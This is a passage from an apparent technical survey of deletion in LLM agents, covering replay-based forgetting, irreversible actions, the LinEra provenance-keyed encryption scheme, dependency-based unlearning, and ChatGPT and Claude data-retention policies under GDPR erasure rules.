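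Replay has a related problem because it reuses part of the cache. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, which eliminated the effect of other users, and compared runs that reused the cache with runs that recomputed it. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. Reusing the cache changed the output of Qwen2.5-7B in 37% of agent sessions at 16-bit precision and 83% at 4-bit precision. On such software, a replay that keeps the first 14 steps could differ from a restart that recomputes them, even though neither contains any trace of the code. Yao and colleagues got 450 exact matches, so their setup evidently didn't have this problem.

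These differences come from rounding, so they don't reveal Alice's code, but they do make an audit harder. If the replayed agent and the twin give different answers, an auditor needs to know whether a leftover trace or noise caused the difference. One solution is to run the twin several times, measure how much the runs differ, and ignore any effect smaller than that, although this could miss a weak trace.

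A session can be replayed exactly, and newer methods do this with less slowdown. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) observed that a local model with a fixed random seed replays exactly when it handles one request at a time. On shared servers, *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring deterministic output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. The system in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. It also gave identical results however the software divided the work between the cache and new computation.

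### Messages that Alice would not have sent

The replay also assumes that its observations match the twin's, which is harder to satisfy because Alice's later messages respond to what the assistant actually said. If it replied "Got it, 74200" at step 15, she might ask at step 16, "Is that the same as the garage?" Without the code, the replayed assistant may ask for it at step 15, and Alice's recorded question doesn't answer that request.

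Yao and colleagues acknowledge that replay doesn't cover human messages that would have been different without the deleted item. Their twin agent reads an edited transcript, so it isn't equivalent to an agent whose user never mentioned a code. This difference couldn't affect their results because their test sessions followed scripts.

Alice's later messages can also reveal information about the deleted code. If she wrote at step 18, "It's the same as my parents' postcode", removing 74200 from the transcript wouldn't remove that clue. The formal definition doesn't handle exact repeats either, because it removes the item only from the observation at step $\tau$. If Alice repeated the code at step 18, the twin would read it there. The replay algorithm removes the item from all later observations, which is closer to what she would want.

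Tool results raise the same difficulty. Suppose the original assistant searched for locksmiths, but the replayed one searches for couriers. The recorded results don't answer the new search, so the software has to run it in the restored environment. That is easy with a copy of a test database, but there may be no way to find out what a live website would have returned at the time of the original session.

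The assumption that the user's later messages didn't depend on the deleted item is most plausible when the item is an instruction hidden in a web page or tool result, because the user may never have seen it. Even then, the agent's response to the instruction could have changed what the user said next.

### Actions that replay can't reverse

If the assistant sent the code to a courier at step 17, replaying the session can't undo that. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always truncate, from the outside world, where only some actions are reversible. Disclosing a secret is usually irreversible, so Alice would do better to change her door code.

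The replayed assistant may then be wrong about the world. Its new history contains no message to the courier, so if Alice asks who can get into the house, it will leave him out. The operator could add a note that the assistant sent him a code, but the twin would have no such note. After an irreversible action, the operator may have to choose between matching the twin and telling the assistant what it did.

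*Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes this as a general problem with restoring agents. Even a perfectly restored checkpoint can leave an agent with memories and external effects that never existed together. The study found such failures in all five agent frameworks it examined.

Restoring a session can also repeat an action. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent transfers money, crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It tries again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a second payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks the paper surveyed ensured that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

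Yao and colleagues simulate consequential tool calls during replay, which prevents a second payment, but the new history may not match what happened. If the original agent ordered from one provider and the replayed agent chooses another, the new history will show an order that nobody placed, while the real order is still on its way.

For each change, some systems record a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, and carry it out when they restore the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this works only if such an action exists and succeeds. Few systems offer even ordinary rollback. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

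### Leaks that the audits could have missed

Except in the test with the two providers, the leakage audits searched for the item's text, so they would miss a vague description of Alice's address or the first two digits of her code. The researchers also tried using a language model to judge the replies, but dropped this method because it reported leaks in 34% of cases after a full restart, when there was nothing to leak.

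They also searched only the answer, tool calls and new memories. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched six parts of an agent's output, including its written reasoning and the results its tools returned. When a secret was in the prompt or a searchable store, two older benchmarks reported no leaks, although the agent revealed it on 22% to 86% of queries. In some cases a filter had removed the secret from the final answer, but it still appeared word for word in a tool result.

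The six-question audit also used small samples. Even if the true leak rate were nearly 10%, there could be no leaks in 30 sessions.

These gaps matter less for replay than for a method that keeps the old suffix, because if the software really discards everything from step 15 onwards, no cached state or note from those steps remains for an audit to miss. A mistake about where the code first entered would be more serious. Suppose that at step 3 the assistant had also loaded an old note containing the code, and the software's records didn't connect that note to Alice's message. Replaying from step 15 would then keep the code in the supposedly clean prefix. The test software labelled the source of every item automatically, which made this mistake unlikely, but an agent with months of notes may have no such labels.

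## Deletion that follows derived memories: provenance, encryption keys and erasure duties

Replay requires a record of where a deleted item first entered a session, and long-term memory needs a similar record. To delete everything that came from Alice's message about her door code, the software must be able to identify the notes the model wrote with that message in its context. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur and colleagues keep such a record and use it to make all of those notes unreadable at once.

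In the main test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters read 128 sessions of LoCoMo dialogue, 2,795 turns in all. For each session, the software also retrieved the three most similar earlier notes and asked the model for a summary and up to eight facts. This produced the 967 derived memories, seven or eight per session. Because the model saw earlier notes, a single turn could influence notes written many sessions later.

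### Copies left in storage

Deleting a row from a database often just marks its space as free. When Ameur and colleagues deleted 35 planted secrets in the ordinary way, all 35 remained in unused pages of the database file. The vector index had only hidden the deleted vectors. After unhiding them, the researchers could pick the true sentence out of 100 similar ones for 26 of the secrets.

They also tried mem0 2.2.1 on six messages containing three secrets. After they searched for each topic and deleted every match, no remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files, in both the history table and the database behind its vector index. In a 60-message run, six secrets were still in the history table after 20 deletions. Backups would hold more copies, which an operator may be unable to edit.

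### Recording what the model saw

The software needs a rule for deciding which records a note came from. Ameur and colleagues compare two:

- **Sound rule:** a note's parents are everything in the model's prompt when it wrote the note.
- **Attributed rule:** its parents are the three items in the prompt whose embeddings are closest to the note's.

Using the sound rule doesn't require knowing how the model works. If neither Alice's message nor anything derived from it was in the prompt that produced a note, that note can't depend on the message. Applying this to each note in order of creation shows that every note not derived from the message, directly or through other notes, is independent of it. The proof assumes that the source records are independent of one another, so it doesn't cover a second message in which Alice repeats the code.

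The attributed rule links far fewer notes, but it can miss a real connection. If the model includes a door code in a long summary, the summary's embedding may be closer to three other messages than to the one that contained the code.

### Keys that depend on other keys

The scheme, LinEra, encrypts each stored item under its own key. The software computes the keys from a master secret $S$ and a random tag $t$ for each item. A source record has the key

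$$k = F(S, t),$$

and a note with parents $p_1, \dots, p_m$ has the key

$$k = \mathrm{HKDF}\big(k_{p_1} \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, k_{p_m} \,\|\, F(S,t)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining end to end and HKDF is a standard function for turning secret values into a new key. For Alice's code this works as follows:

1. The software computes a key for her message from the master secret.
2. It computes the summary's key from the keys of everything the model read that evening, including her message.
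3. It computes the profile entry's key from the summary's key, among others.
4. When Alice deletes the message, the software changes the master secret so that nobody can compute the message's key again. The summary's key then can't be computed either, nor can the profile entry's.

Deleting the encryption keys makes the notes unreadable without the software having to find them. This includes old copies in backups and unused database pages, because they need the same keys.

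Step 4 has to remove one key and leave all the others available. LinEra does this with a binary tree of secret values, in which a one-way function computes each value from the one above it. Suppose the tags had only three bits and Alice's message had the tag 010. At first the software stores only the top of the tree, from which it can compute all eight keys. To delete the key for 010, it discards the top and stores three lower values instead: one for the tags starting with 1, one for those starting with 00, and one for 011. The software can compute the other seven keys from these values, but nobody can work back up the tree to compute the key for 010.

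Real tags have 32 bits, so each deletion adds at most 32 small values to the stored secret. After 100 deletions, the secret took up about 95 kilobytes. With a million items in memory, a deletion took 9 milliseconds when each note depended only on original messages.

Embeddings need the same protection because an attacker could try to recover the text from them. LinEra encrypts them in groups, using a key that depends on every item's key. To delete an item, it decrypts the group, removes that item's vector and encrypts the remaining vectors under a new key.

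### What a later thief can learn

The scheme is meant to withstand a thief who has seen every encrypted file and later steals the current master secret as well. Protecting earlier deletions from a later theft of the keys is called forward security. Ameur and colleagues define it through a game:

1. The attacker chooses two texts of equal length, such as a summary containing 74200 and the same summary containing 31865.
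2. The software stores one of them at random, as a note derived from Alice's message.
3. It forgets the message.
4. The attacker receives every file ever written and the current master secret, and guesses which text the software stored.

If $b$ is the right answer and $b'$ is the guess, the attacker's advantage is

$$\left|\,2\Pr(b' = b) - 1\,\right|,$$

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. Ameur and colleagues prove that it is negligible under standard cryptographic assumptions. With a leftover embedding, a thief could try all 100,000 door codes and see which fits best. Here there is nothing to compare the guesses with.

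Encrypting each item with its own unrelated key fails this test, because the summary's key still works after the message's key is deleted. The table shows how many of the 35 secrets leaked in some form, including those where only the topic remained.

| Method | Secrets found in raw files | Secrets leaked by any route | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| One unrelated key per item | 0 | 22 | 35 |
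| LinEra, attributed rule | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| LinEra, sound rule | 0 | 0 | 526 |

A 7-billion-parameter model copied secrets into its notes more often. With unrelated keys, 67 of 71 secrets leaked. Under the attributed rule, the topic of 13 leaked, and under the sound rule, none did.

### The cost to other memories

The sound rule removes many notes that have nothing to do with the secret. In the main test, deleting one turn removed 58 derived memories on average, about 6% of the total. If a user deletes a random share $p$ of all turns, a note based on $f$ turns survives only if none of them is among those deleted. The probability of that is roughly

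$$(1-p)^f.$$

If 1% of turns are deleted, a note based on four turns has a 4% chance of being lost, and one based on 100 turns has a 63% chance. Notes often depend on that many turns indirectly, because a summary that draws on older summaries also depends on all the turns they were based on.

Ameur and colleagues therefore tried having the model write notes from four turns at a time, without showing it earlier notes. They also tried rewriting the lost notes from the remaining records. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model after deleting 1% of turns. The token F1 scores cover only questions whose evidence survived.

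| How the model writes notes | Average turns behind a note | Notes lost | F1 before deletion | F1 after deletion | F1 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions, with earlier notes | 181.5 | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Four turns at a time | 3.8 | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

Shorter inputs improved the answers even before any deletion. They also made the model slightly more likely to copy secrets word for word, so tracking derived notes matters more in this setup. A model that isn't given its earlier notes presumably can't update them, which could leave two conflicting addresses for Alice in memory.

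Rewriting works only if the system has kept the original messages, and some memory systems store only summaries. Without rewriting, mem0 kept only 1 of 11 memories in the short run and 3 of 130 in the longer one. By default, it shows the model the last ten messages, so most new notes depended on a deleted message.

### What destroying a key can't reach

LinEra can't trace a derived memory to its source if the link between them was never recorded. Suppose a calendar tool reads Alice's memory outside the framework and adds the entry "courier: use the usual five digits, 74200". If the agent later reads that entry, LinEra will store it as a new source record with no connection to her message, so it will remain after her message is deleted. Paraphrases that arrive this way also survive, as do notes based on other evidence, such as the injector prescription that points to her allergy.

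Ameur and colleagues inserted each secret into a finished dialogue, so the tests didn't include replies to the secrets. In a real conversation, the assistant might reply to Alice's message with "Got it, 74200". If the software stored that reply as an ordinary incoming message, deleting Alice's message wouldn't remove the reply.

The guarantee also requires the old master secret to be gone, because a backup that contained it would make the deleted notes readable again. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys, or in a sealed file. The guarantee doesn't cover anything that left the system before the deletion or anything in working memory at the time. An assistant with the message still in its context could therefore keep using the code until its session ended.

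Someone with the files can still see each item's size, creation time and links to other items. A thief might learn that Alice deleted a message with 40 derived notes, but not the message's contents.

Some memory systems don't store separate records. Lin and colleagues describe one, MemT-1.0, that keeps its memory in a single matrix and modifies it with each update. Under the sound rule, that matrix would depend on every message so far, so deleting any one message would mean discarding or rebuilding the whole memory.

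### Sparing notes that have other support

One way to lose fewer notes is to keep those also derived from records the user hasn't deleted. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with dependency counts. When a user deletes a record, the software lowers the count of each item linked to it and removes items whose count reaches zero. It marks certain other notes as outdated. On three sets of medical questions, accuracy on the deleted material fell from 68–84% to 14–30%, while accuracy on the rest changed by at most two percentage points.

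Keeping a derived memory while other sources still support it works well for an entry such as "Alice" in a graph of people and places, which dozens of other messages support, but it is risky for text. If a weekly summary draws on 30 messages and Alice deletes one, the software may keep the summary because 29 remain, even though it still contains the code from her deleted message. The formal definition in *Agentic Unlearning* is stricter than the procedure and requires removing every note that descends from the deleted record. Rewriting the summary from the other 29 messages would remove the code and preserve most of the content.

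Removing descendants also matters when the deleted item is harmful. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent repeatedly wrote new skills based on old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all of it.

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, applies the same idea to the conversation itself. A reply depends on every message in the model's context when it wrote that reply. The set to delete along with a message $m$ is

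$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\, m \in \mathrm{context}(m')} \mathrm{Dep}(m').$$

An ordinary chatbot always reads the latest exchange before replying, so deleting one message would also require deleting every later reply, as in replay. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, instead gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the new one. This is similar to writing notes from four turns at a time.

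In a test with 100 invented people, GPT-5-nano still answered 98.5% of questions about a fact after the user had asked it to remove that fact. With DeLLM it answered 2.5%, close to the 1.7% for a model with no memory, and it still answered every question about the other facts. In a test on 20 of these people with GPT-4.1-nano, deleting messages by similarity alone could match DeLLM's deletion rate only by removing so much that accuracy on the other facts fell to 26%. DeLLM's short context can reduce accuracy. On 100 conversations between pairs of people, GPT-5-nano answered 69% of questions correctly with DeLLM and 76% with the full history. On a longer set of facts about TOFU's invented authors, DeLLM did slightly better than the full history, with 84% against 82%.

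DeLLM doesn't treat a user's own messages as derived from one another. If Alice wrote that her code was the same as her parents' postcode, that message would stay unless the search run for her deletion request found it. Ohrimenko also allows the software to hide messages instead of erasing them, so DeLLM by itself doesn't deal with copies in storage.

### Finding the right record to delete

Even a complete record of links doesn't help if the software starts from the wrong message. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tested this step with ForgetEval, a benchmark in which each case asks a memory system to replace or delete a fact, then checks whether the old text still appears among the top ten search results. Yang compared 13 configurations on 385 difficult cases and argued that the stage at which a system uses a language model determines which cases fail.

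The table gives the share of cases passed by mem0 and by Lethe, Yang's own store.

| Type of case | Lethe, no model | mem0, no model | mem0, model used when saving | Lethe, model used when deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same identifier written differently | 5% | 47% | 100% | 92% |
| The same name in another script | 0% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Two identifiers that start alike | 82% | 31% | 0% | 79% |
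| A series of dated updates | 100% | 100% | 8% | 100% |

Without a model, Lethe matches words, so it can tell similar email addresses apart but doesn't recognise a name in Greek letters. In mem0, using a model to process facts as they arrived solved the problem of different spellings, but mem0 then tended to link new facts to old ones without deleting the old ones. A model can also compare the deletion request with the candidate records before anything is removed. Adding this step raised Lethe's overall score from 63% to 92% and that of LangGraph's store from 63% to 93%.

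Results depend on more than the stage at which a model is used. OpenMemory, which searches by vector similarity without a language model, passed 97% of the cases with different spellings and all of those with different scripts. A weaker model at the deletion stage raised Lethe's score only to 77%. Adding a model improved scores by 12 to 18 points on 77 cases written by outside contributors, compared with 28 to 30 points on Yang's own cases.

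ForgetEval tests only search results, so a system could pass every case and still have the deleted text in its history table, as mem0 did.

### What ChatGPT and Claude delete

Users of the consumer products have to do much of the work of tracing copies themselves. The table combines information from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the two companies' memory pages. The OpenAI pages date from October and November 2026, and the Anthropic pages from July and August.

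| After a user deletes a chat | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The chat in the user's account | Disappears at once | Disappears at once |
| The chat on the company's systems | Scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days | Deleted within 30 days |
| Separate memories made from it | Stay until the user deletes them | Stay until the user deletes them |
| An overall memory summary | No stated deadline for an update | Updated within 24 hours, in the older enterprise version only |

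Both companies make exceptions. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed the link to the user's account. Anthropic keeps chats that its safety systems flag as violating its usage policy for up to two years, and feedback data for five. If a user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep de-identified data for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from models that Anthropic has already trained.

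Claude's older memory came closer to closure deletion, because its summary changed with the underlying conversations. The newer version lists what Claude remembers by topic. Users can read and delete each topic, which is easier than finding one detail in a long summary, but they have to know that they need to delete it.

In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to something without deleting its source. OpenAI warns that the memory summary may leave out things ChatGPT can still draw on, so a user can't confirm a deletion by reading the summary. Files that ChatGPT has saved separately from a chat also have to be deleted separately.

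None of these four pages explains what happens to embeddings computed from a deleted chat. The companies describe the lifetime of KV caches in separate developer documentation.

Other products have similar gaps. Ohrimenko removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot said it wouldn't retain the fact, then mentioned it again because the original message was still in the chat. Deleting individual prompts in Google's Gemini left replies from which the deleted information could still be inferred. For Claude Tag, a beta feature that works in Slack, Anthropic says that deleting a Slack message doesn't remove it from a transcript that already includes it.

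### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". Computer scientists have turned this into different technical requirements. Yang uses Article 17 as the model for permanently deleting records that match an identifier, such as everything stored under an email address. Ameur and colleagues argue that the harder part is erasing what the system inferred from a message. A summary that mentions Alice's code but not her email address might survive under the first reading, but the second would require erasing it too.

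Neither reading is a legal ruling. Ameur and colleagues suggest that an operator using LinEra could show that no key that can decrypt a deleted message or its derived notes exists anywhere. Their proof can't establish that on its own, because it assumes that nobody kept the old master secret. An auditor would have to check how the operator stores and backs up its keys, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether encrypted text that nobody can read counts as erased.
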